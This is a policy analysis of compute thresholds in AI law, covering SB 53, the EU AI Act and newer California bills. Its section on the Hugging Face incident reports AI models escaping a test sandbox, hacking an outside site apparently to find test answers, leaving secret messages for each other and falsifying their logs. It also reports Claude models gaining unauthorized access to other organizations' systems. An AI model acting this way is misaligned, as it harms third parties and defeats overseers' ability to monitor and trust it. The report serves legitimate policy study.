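With the financial thresholds in place, the duties would mostly favor newcomers over established companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would pay for evaluators and risk reports, while a start-up with a similar product would pay nothing until it had grown large. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture, which holds only if newcomers pay costs that established companies can absorb. The established companies could still benefit if they shaped the standards that newcomers would later have to meet.

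Some AI safety advocates suspect Anthropic of a different kind of self-interest. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of its stated concerns about safety. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal from Obernolte and Trahan. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

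Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Cimino replied that the damage figures came straight from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. These critics think the duties might be cheap because they accomplish too little, a possibility that the argument from developers' resources does not address. They are not worried that the duties cost too much.

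Sacks would rather rely on product liability than government approval to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under product liability, a company pays for the damage its product causes. This costs a careful developer little in advance and requires no compute threshold, but it does not exempt the small firms Sacks wants to protect. A $100 million judgment that a large company can survive would bankrupt a start-up and leave most of the victims unpaid. Anthropic's framework would keep liability alongside the new duties, since complying with a federal law would not protect a developer from state-law claims.

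### Costs passed on to others

Duties on a firm's suppliers can affect it even if it has no legal duties of its own. This matters most for firms that build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them.

The direct burden on these users is small. In the EU, a company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would become the provider of a new model only if it used at least one-third of the original training compute, which would cost about $18 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that used 1 percent would spend about $530,000 and stay far below the limit. In the US, Anthropic's financial tests would exempt nearly everyone who adapts models on a small scale.

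The greater risk is that the original developer stops publishing its models. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could, in extreme cases, require a company to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do this within hours, but one that has published the parameters cannot recall the copies. A large developer facing penalties that grow with its worldwide revenue might therefore keep its next model closed. Start-ups, researchers and hobbyists would then lose a free model, even though no law applied to them.

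Money tests cannot prevent this, because they exempt the small users of a model but not its large developer. How much users would lose depends on which models remain available. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is an estimated 3 percent below the 10^25 line, so a developer in that position might have no new duties at all. If the most powerful open models are also the most dangerous, a developer's decision not to publish one could even be what the law was meant to achieve. But users would still lose access to that model, and a count of covered firms does not include that loss.

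The choice of financial test also matters for open-weight developers. A company that gives its best model away may earn little from it, so a test of AI revenue alone could exempt even a very large company. SB 53 would count the company's income from advertising or online sales, and Anthropic's version covers the same case with an alternative test of research spending.

Customers would hardly notice the cost of compliance. If a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the full $10 million, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 40 cents. With $10 billion in revenue, the increase would be 2 cents. Competition from exempt firms would make even these increases hard to pass on.

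## Which dangerous models does a high line leave out?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it covered too few models. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", a passage quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

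According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed an earlier draft of SB 53 in response to the bill's opponents. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law therefore reliably exempts smaller models, but even if one proves dangerous, no official can lower the threshold to cover it.

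### Models with one dangerous skill

The US government had already accepted in 2023 that a single threshold would not suit every kind of model. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousandth of its general one. Biological models can become very good at their subject with far less compute than general models need, because they train entirely on sequences such as DNA or proteins, while general models train mostly on language, facts and computer code.

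At $2 per chip-hour, a final training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could pay. The claim that only wealthy firms cross the line is therefore false for specialized models. A government that wants to cover them has to accept some burden on researchers or find a way to tell the risky models from the rest. The 10^23 line did not clearly separate the two, since Hooker saw no sign that the one model known to exceed it was riskier than its predecessors.

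The lower threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order, and the state laws have not replaced it. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which developers build for general use, so it probably would not cover a purely biological model, even one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Some harmful systems need almost no compute. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It scored people on attributes such as income and dual nationality, and the false accusations that followed led to unjust debts, separated families and suicides. The case is a good reason to regulate how governments use software of any size, but it has little bearing on where to set a compute threshold, because the program would have fallen far below both 10^25 and 10^26.

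### The same ability for less compute

General models can also become dangerous below a fixed line, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Developers find better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods, so each ability takes less compute to reach than it did before. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen to:

C(t) = C(0) x 2^(-t/h)

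Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations today and h is nine months. Three years contain four halvings, so the requirement falls by a factor of 16:

10^26 / 16 ≈ 6 x 10^24

A model with that ability would then be exempt under both the American and the European threshold. By the same arithmetic, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations at the end of those three years would match one that took 1.6 x 10^27 at the start. The law would therefore exempt increasingly capable models each year without any change to its text.

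The table shows how long it would take for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, estimated at 9.4 x 10^26 operations, to fall below each threshold. These times depend heavily on the nine-month figure, which is one of the estimates that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

| Halving time | What 10^26 becomes after three years | Astra's ability fits under 10^26 after | Astra's ability fits under 10^25 after |
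|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 x 10^24 | 19 months | 39 months |
| 9 months | 6.3 x 10^24 | 29 months | 59 months |
| 12 months | 1.3 x 10^25 | 39 months | 79 months |
| 18 months | 2.5 x 10^25 | 58 months | 118 months |

A single halving time is a simplification. Some improvements help very large training runs more than small ones, and progress on ordinary language tests may not carry over to a specific dangerous skill. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to train a model with Astra's abilities would fall below the American line within five years.

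### Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the public the first direct evidence of how far this had gone at a leading company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) summarizes his statement.

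McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. That most of the company's models fall below the line means little on its own, because the company sells small, cheap models alongside its flagships, and nobody would expect those to cross it. More importantly, some of the models below the line advanced the frontier, though it is unclear whether they were the best models overall or only at particular tasks, such as programming.

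backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. That makes them roughly comparable with SB 53's threshold, which counts the same stages. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov observes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 is probably above it too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below. He had previously guessed about 3 x 10^26 for the Opus 4 generation, so a careful outsider may have overestimated by a factor of three or more.

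If Nesov's new guesses are right, Mythos and Fable make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law did not require a transparency report when the company released Opus 4.8, and it did not require the company's safety framework to cover that model. Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill, but if it had not started a training run above 10^26 operations by January 1, 2026, when the law took effect, it had no duties under the law that day.

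The disclosure also allows a rough check on the halving time. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 x 10^26 operations and came out in February 2025. At most 22 months later, Anthropic released stronger models that had taken less than 10^26:

h ≤ 22 / log2(4.6) ≈ 10 months

If the estimate for Grok 3 is twice the true figure, the estimated halving time rises to about 18 months, and if it is half the true figure, the halving time falls to about 7. The comparison is also between two companies, and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than its rivals did in early 2025, which would make the industry's progress look faster than it was. Nesov, working from published training data, guesses that methods introduced in 2026 gave about a threefold gain, which implies a halving time of 7.6 months if the gain took a year. Nine months therefore seems a reasonable working figure, but anything from seven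 to eighteen is possible.

McCandlish expects the pace to increase as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI development, but he thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify his numbers, and a company has some reason to advertise its efficiency. But publishing them gave information to competitors and strengthened the case for the lower line of 10^25, which Anthropic supports even though McCandlish said it would probably affect his company more than most others.

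Other data fit his account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. But the largest known training run only doubled in size between February 2025 and September 2026. These periods only partly overlap, and unpublished runs may have been larger. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration began around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

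### Gains that come after pre-training

On the day of McCandlish's statement, Anthropic published figures on the effect of reinforcement learning. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but replied that pre-training loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning.

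oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, reproduces his examples. Four OpenAI models show the effect best. A lower loss is better, and so is a higher score on the capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

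Compute thresholds can still capture some of this gain, because SB 53 and the European Commission both count reinforcement learning. But one operation of reinforcement learning may add more ability than one operation of pre-training, and a threshold counts them equally. The May 2026 list of models above 10^26 operations includes GPT-4.5 but not o3. If those estimates are right, the American threshold covered the weaker of two OpenAI models from the first half of 2025 and missed the stronger one. This example depends on the latest estimate for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI's earlier one put that model below the threshold too.

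According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because companies could change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and because they might respond to a cap by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A threshold that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would create the same incentive to rely on reinforcement learning.

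DeepSeek-R1 had brought the problem to public attention in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 x (3.7 x 10^10) x (1.48 x 10^13) ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

The original training run behind R1 used a third of the compute set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. Later training would have had to use twice as much compute as the original run for R1 to reach even the European threshold. Van der Geest argues that R1 undermines compute thresholds because it performed about as well as much larger models from leading developers. R1 does show that a model could come close to the leaders while staying far below the threshold. But most leading models of the time were not yet dangerous themselves,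 so coming close to them does not show that R1 was dangerous.

DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, which it published for anyone to download. This process, called distillation, can give a model below a threshold some of the abilities of a model above it, though usually not all of them. If those abilities include helping with a cyberattack, the law may require safety tests for the larger model but not for the smaller one, which people can run at home.

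A model can also become more capable during use, by doing more computation for each answer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that larger pre-training runs were bringing diminishing returns and that companies were turning instead to reasoning models, which work this way, a shift that would weaken laws based on the size of a training run. Pre-training has kept growing, as GPT-6 Astra's size shows, but companies did turn to reasoning models.

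Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate implies that, on some tasks, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 by doing 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved one would cost $1 to $10. A company with millions of users could hardly afford that for every question, but a criminal with fifty questions would pay $50 to $500. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get out of it.

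### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a cyberattack by OpenAI's models became the first serious test of SB 53. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

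According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The company detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

At that hearing, on August 10, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. "Threshold" could mean the amount of training compute or the seriousness of the incident. The office's later explanation suggests seriousness, since a spokesperson said that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

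OpenAI had to report the attack only if the company was a frontier developer, the attack involved a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI was almost certainly a frontier developer, since it had probably begun to train GPT-6 Astra by then. Whether the model exceeded 10^26 operations is unknown, because OpenAI keeps its training compute secret.

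The definition is the most likely obstacle. According to National Law Review, it covers theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The attack injured nobody, and its known damage was far below the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic.

The remaining case, deception, is less clear. The research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the models had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to deception during a test designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking. A lawyer could argue that the falsified logs fall outside the exclusion, although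 the law also requires that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has not accepted the state's reading as final. Her office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

In IT之家's summary, McCandlish instead says that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. But he also says that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so he may not know whether OpenAI's models were below the threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill had the same compute threshold plus a cost test, so if Wiener is right, the threshold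 isn't why the attack fell outside the rules.

On the state's reading, the present definition was enough to exclude the incident because the attack injured nobody, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable. The compute threshold may have excluded it too. Even under a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if a model above 10^26 took part.

The state's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The announcement of its findings, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommends broader incident reporting, which would address the definition. It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which suggests that state officials find the law's coverage too narrow as well. Neither recommendation settles whether OpenAI's models were above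 the line in July. Bauer-Kahan's bill of December 2026 would change both parts of the law, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its new compute line as 10^25.

McCandlish's explanation may fit his own company, Anthropic, better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If those models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would have kept the cases out of SB 53 even under a much broader definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

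### Does compute still pick out the strongest models?

Supporters of a high line can accept that it misses some models and still defend it as the best simple way to find the most dangerous ones. A California Legislature analysis quotes backers of SB 53, who argued that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars to build the most advanced models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as targeting the firms that build the most consequential models.

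The cases above allow a test of this defense. Several entries rest on outside estimates or guesses.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9.4 x 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | not published | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | No | Some of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | Unknown | Probably |
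| OpenAI o3 | not on the May 2026 list | Apparently not | Probably |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 9.7 x 10^24 | No | Too close to tell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.3 x 10^24 | No | No |

The defense holds up fairly well for the most capable models. Astra is among the strongest models on the market and has the highest compute estimate, and Anthropic's best models are probably above the line too. The threshold also works better for identifying companies than for identifying models. OpenAI, xAI and probably Anthropic have each trained at least one model above 10^26, so each has to publish a safety framework if it passes the revenue test. But duties that depend on a particular model, such as the transparency report at release, don't cover models below the line.

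The defense of a high line fails for models just below the top. The American line leaves out models that advanced the frontier in 2026, as well as o3, which was stronger than a model the line probably covers. It also leaves out developers who never train anything that large, including the Chinese companies whose open-weight models anyone can download.

Open-weight models are a particular concern because nobody can withdraw them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this even more worrying than OpenAI's loss of control. Models that people can run on their own machines very likely fall below a 10^26 threshold, and their developers cannot see what users do with them.

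Matias and Zhang conclude that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. The Hugging Face attack supports part of their argument. With their filters on and no path to the internet, the same models would have done no harm, yet their training compute would have been the same. But the attack also required unusual skill, which tools do not give a weak model, and compute is still one sign of that skill.

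A high line could also be useful if dangerous abilities appeared first in the largest models. Regulators would then see each new danger while only a few companies could afford to build such models, and would have some time to prepare before others could reproduce it cheaply. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every nine months, a model with Astra's abilities would fit under 10^26 in early 2029, which would give regulators about two and a half years.

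The margin may be much smaller for Anthropic's models. Nesov guesses that training Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 operations and that newer methods need about two-thirds fewer. If so, a developer using those methods could train an equally capable model today with about 10^26 operations, right at the line, and further efficiency gains would bring the number below it.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens the case for this kind of early warning. If models below 10^26 have already advanced the frontier, a new danger could first appear below the line, where the law would give no warning. Brookings reports that some critics of SB 53 fear companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold. Anthropic's models show that a company can also end up there by training efficiently. A threshold of 10^25 would cover some of those models, but it would still have missed DeepSeek-R1, which used a third of that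 compute.

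## Can a threshold stay narrow and still catch the models that matter?

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations exempts start-ups but misses some of the strongest models of 2026. A threshold of 10^25 catches more of them, but it also covers companies that can rent a few thousand chips for three months. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition imposes unnecessary rules on relatively benign models, and argues for a definition that can change.

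Legislators can change the threshold as technology develops, or tie it to the largest training run so that it adjusts automatically. They can base rules on tests of what models can do, or on company size. They can also attach light duties to a low threshold and heavy ones to a high threshold. A good rule would spare small developers of harmless models, catch dangerous models, and let developers know before training whether it applies to them.

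Developers need early notice because some duties, such as protecting a model against theft, have to start during training. A start-up that can't predict whether it will be covered also has to budget for the worst case. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the part of SB 53 that requires a yearly review, favors definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine their status early.

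### Moving the line

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to raise and to lower a threshold. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk. They may also want to raise it when cheaper chips bring start-ups and academics within its reach, or when defenses improve. For example, a model with a given hacking skill does less damage once companies have used AI to repair their own software. The main reason to lower a threshold is that algorithms become more efficient, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. A rise in the number of skilled criminals would be another reason.

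Several of these reasons can apply at once. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 today. To stand for the same ability in three years, the threshold would have to fall to about 6 x 10^24 at a nine-month halving time. If the legislature instead wants a run at the threshold to cost the same as today, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, the threshold has to rise:

10^26 x 1.3^3 ≈ 2.2 x 10^26

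The two thresholds differ by a factor of 35. The lower one would cover final training runs that cost only about $2 million to $4 million by then. The higher one would exempt a model as capable as one that takes 3.5 x 10^27 operations to train today, almost four times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model of a given size but do not change how dangerous that model is. A government that raises its threshold for this reason accepts more risk in return for a lighter regulatory burden. A separate revenue or spending test partly avoids this trade-off. If that test exempts small firms, the government can lower the compute threshold as models reach the same ability with less compute, without regulating those firms.

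The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when the thresholds need to change to "reflect the state of the art". The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons for a change, but it does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, but it would have to rise to keep up with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler criticize the article for not including two other reasons, better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope. According to Rijo, the threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026, so the Commission had not changed it in the Act's first two years.

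The Commission can exempt a single model above the threshold or designate one below it, which softens the effects of a badly set threshold. The criteria for designation include the quality of the training data and the number of users, and the Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. But user numbers exist only after release, so a developer below the threshold can't be sure in advance that it will stay outside the rules.

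No one in California has a comparable power. SB 1047 would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis of proposed amendments. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must review the compute threshold and the revenue test together and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The department took public comments until the end of May 2026. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing date.

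Heim and Koessler's standard is to reconsider a threshold at least every couple of months, so even a prompt yearly review would be slow. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it grows by about a quarter in two months, but it quadruples between yearly reviews, before the legislature has begun to debate a change.

The existing threshold also limits what reviewers can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. But developers have to publish reports mainly about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if a smaller model is dangerous, the state has to find out some other way. Californians learned that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with models below the threshold only because the company chose to disclose it.

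### A line that moves by itself

A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, so an agency doesn't have to keep updating it. Heim and Koessler describe one version tied to the model with the most training compute and another set at a tenth of that amount. Kumar and Manning forecast that the second version would keep the number of newly covered models at about 14 to 16 a year.

The main drawback of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run is that a model can leave the law's scope without becoming any safer. After Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 x 10^25 operations, and OpenAI's GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 x 10^25, would have been above it. When Astra appeared in September 2026, the threshold would have risen to 9.4 x 10^25 and GPT-5 would have dropped below it, although anyone able to cause harm with GPT-5 could still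 have done so.

A supporter could reply that the newer model also strengthens defenders, so the older one matters less. This argument may hold for cyberattacks, where companies can use the best available model to check their own systems. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because defending against them also requires vaccines and hospital beds, which a better chatbot doesn't provide by itself.

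A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady by exempting increasingly capable ones, so exempt models become more capable faster than under a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, then over a year the best model exempt under a fixed threshold improves as though its compute had grown about 2.5-fold. If the threshold also rises fourfold that year, the improvement is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

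Developers would also find it harder to predict whether they would be covered, because that would depend on the sizes of their competitors' largest runs, which are mostly secret. A company that plans a run of 1.2 x 10^26 operations would be covered today, but not if a competitor finished a run of 2 x 10^27 first. One company could even exempt all the others with a single run of 10^28 operations, which would lift the threshold above Astra but cost at least $7 billion.

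A regulator could reduce these problems by collecting compute figures in confidence and publishing a single threshold each January. Each model would keep the threshold that applied when its training began for as long as it stayed on the market. Developers would then know which threshold applied to them, and no model would lose coverage because other developers used more compute. But the rule would need an agency, and the number of covered models could grow if companies kept old ones on sale. Heim and Koessler would in any case let regulators override an automatic rule as they learned more about which models are risky.

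### Testing abilities directly

Most proposals use a compute threshold to select models, then capability thresholds to determine which safeguards those models need. Capability thresholds could also replace the compute threshold in determining which models the law covers, which would bring its scope closer to what governments worry about.

But developers would find it much harder to know in time whether the rules cover them, because they can't test a model before it exists and, as Heim and Koessler note, forecasts of abilities are unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change test results a great deal, and regulators often lack the expertise to check the results.

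A start-up with a harmless model would have to pay for tests to prove it, whereas with a compute threshold it could get the same answer by doing a multiplication.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. They argue that this would be especially harmful now because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. They are open to an additional rule for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but want legislators to write it cautiously.

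Effective compute is a compromise between the two kinds of threshold. It measures how much compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using the methods of a reference date. If today's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2024, a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 2 x 10^26 on the 2024 scale. A fixed limit on effective compute would therefore not become looser as methods improved. Heim and Koessler nevertheless advise against using it in law for now. Researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, the true figure is known only after training, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors.

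### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the developer. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, starts from a kind of model that SB 1047 did not anticipate. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to capture the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI instead released o1, which gained much of its strength from reinforcement learning and from longer computation on each question. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold.

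They also doubt that legislators can define training compute well enough. A run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, so someone has to decide whether the lost work counts. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. If a covered model discovers a better design and its developer uses it for a much smaller model, someone has to decide whether the smaller model is covered too. The Commission has since answered some of these questions for Europe in its guidelines. In the US, each state could answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

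Their strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that guard the models. A company could also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Neither might be alarming alone, but together they could be. American law regulates banks as institutions for a similar reason, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

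Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, draft a rule for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, so this rule would give early notice. Start-ups with ordinary budgets would be exempt. Covered companies would report new dangers at regular intervals, so no one would need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

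A company might split its research among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one. Only a few firms are near the frontier, so such a split would be easy to notice.

Small developers of dangerous models are a harder problem. A whole project to train a model above 10^25 operations costs up to about $56 million, if the final run takes a quarter of the total, as estimated earlier. A company that spends $900 million a year on research could complete sixteen such projects a year without having any duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue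 that the leading firms would still need special rules. Their response is reasonable, but the spread of dangerous abilities to smaller developers is also the main worry about efficient models.

A wider set of financial tests would catch more of these firms. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI employees, among other signs of size. The capital test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. The list also includes a compute threshold of 10^26 that a commission could adjust, and the initiative separately requires that the firm's systems meet a capability standard. Such a long definition is hard to escape, but a growing company would also struggle to work out whether it is covered.

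### Light duties low, heavy duties high

A law can also use more than one threshold. The EU has two: the Commission's figure of 10^23 FLOP helps identify models with basic documentation duties, and 10^25 FLOP triggers the rules on systemic risk. SB 53 also has two levels, but separates them by revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a committee first proposed a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised it to $500 million, so a company with $300 million in sales has only the lighter duties.

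A version based on compute alone might require developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the state and report serious incidents, and require those above 10^26 to also hire outside auditors. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. If the notification and reporting duties cost a developer $100,000 a year, then to justify that cost they would have to prevent only a hundredth as much expected harm as the full set of duties in the earlier $10 million budget.

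The lower threshold would also give the state some of the evidence its reviews now lack. Officials would learn how many models fall between the thresholds, who trains them and what goes wrong with them. Developers could work out their duties before training a model.

But light duties do little to stop a dangerous model. If a company trains one with 5 x 10^25 operations, the state would hear about it but couldn't demand an audit. The law could require a short set of tests at the lower level and move any model with alarming results to the higher one. This would bring back some of the uncertainty of a capability threshold, though only for models close to being dangerous. It would also bring back some of the incentive to test carelessly, unless someone other than the developer ran the tests.

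### California's next attempt

California's November 2026 review, as the Governor announced it, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The announcement names no compute threshold. Applied literally to all AI companies, the standards and testing would burden thousands of firms that never train a large model.

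The two main bills that followed on December 7 are narrower. According to Mowshowitz, they implement the review's recommendations and in some places go further. Both set the threshold at 10^25 operations, the European figure, while SB 53 uses 10^26.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53, lowering the compute threshold but reserving the most intrusive oversight for large developers. Developers would have to assess severe dangers, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that evaluators assigned by the state would oversee large frontier developers. State assignment would give companies less opportunity to choose a lenient evaluator. The state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training,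 use or release.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a compute test with a spending test. It covers a "very large frontier developer", which *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as one that has trained at least one model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past twelve months. That spending includes computation and staff pay. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) says the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, far fewer companies than have trained a model above 10^25.

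These companies would face much heavier duties than any current state law imposes. From April 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of their computing power they can devote to frontier research. It would also make them wait after a model's last training update before using that model to automate their own research, though they could sell it to customers in the meantime. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet estimate what it would cost them. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, but independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028.

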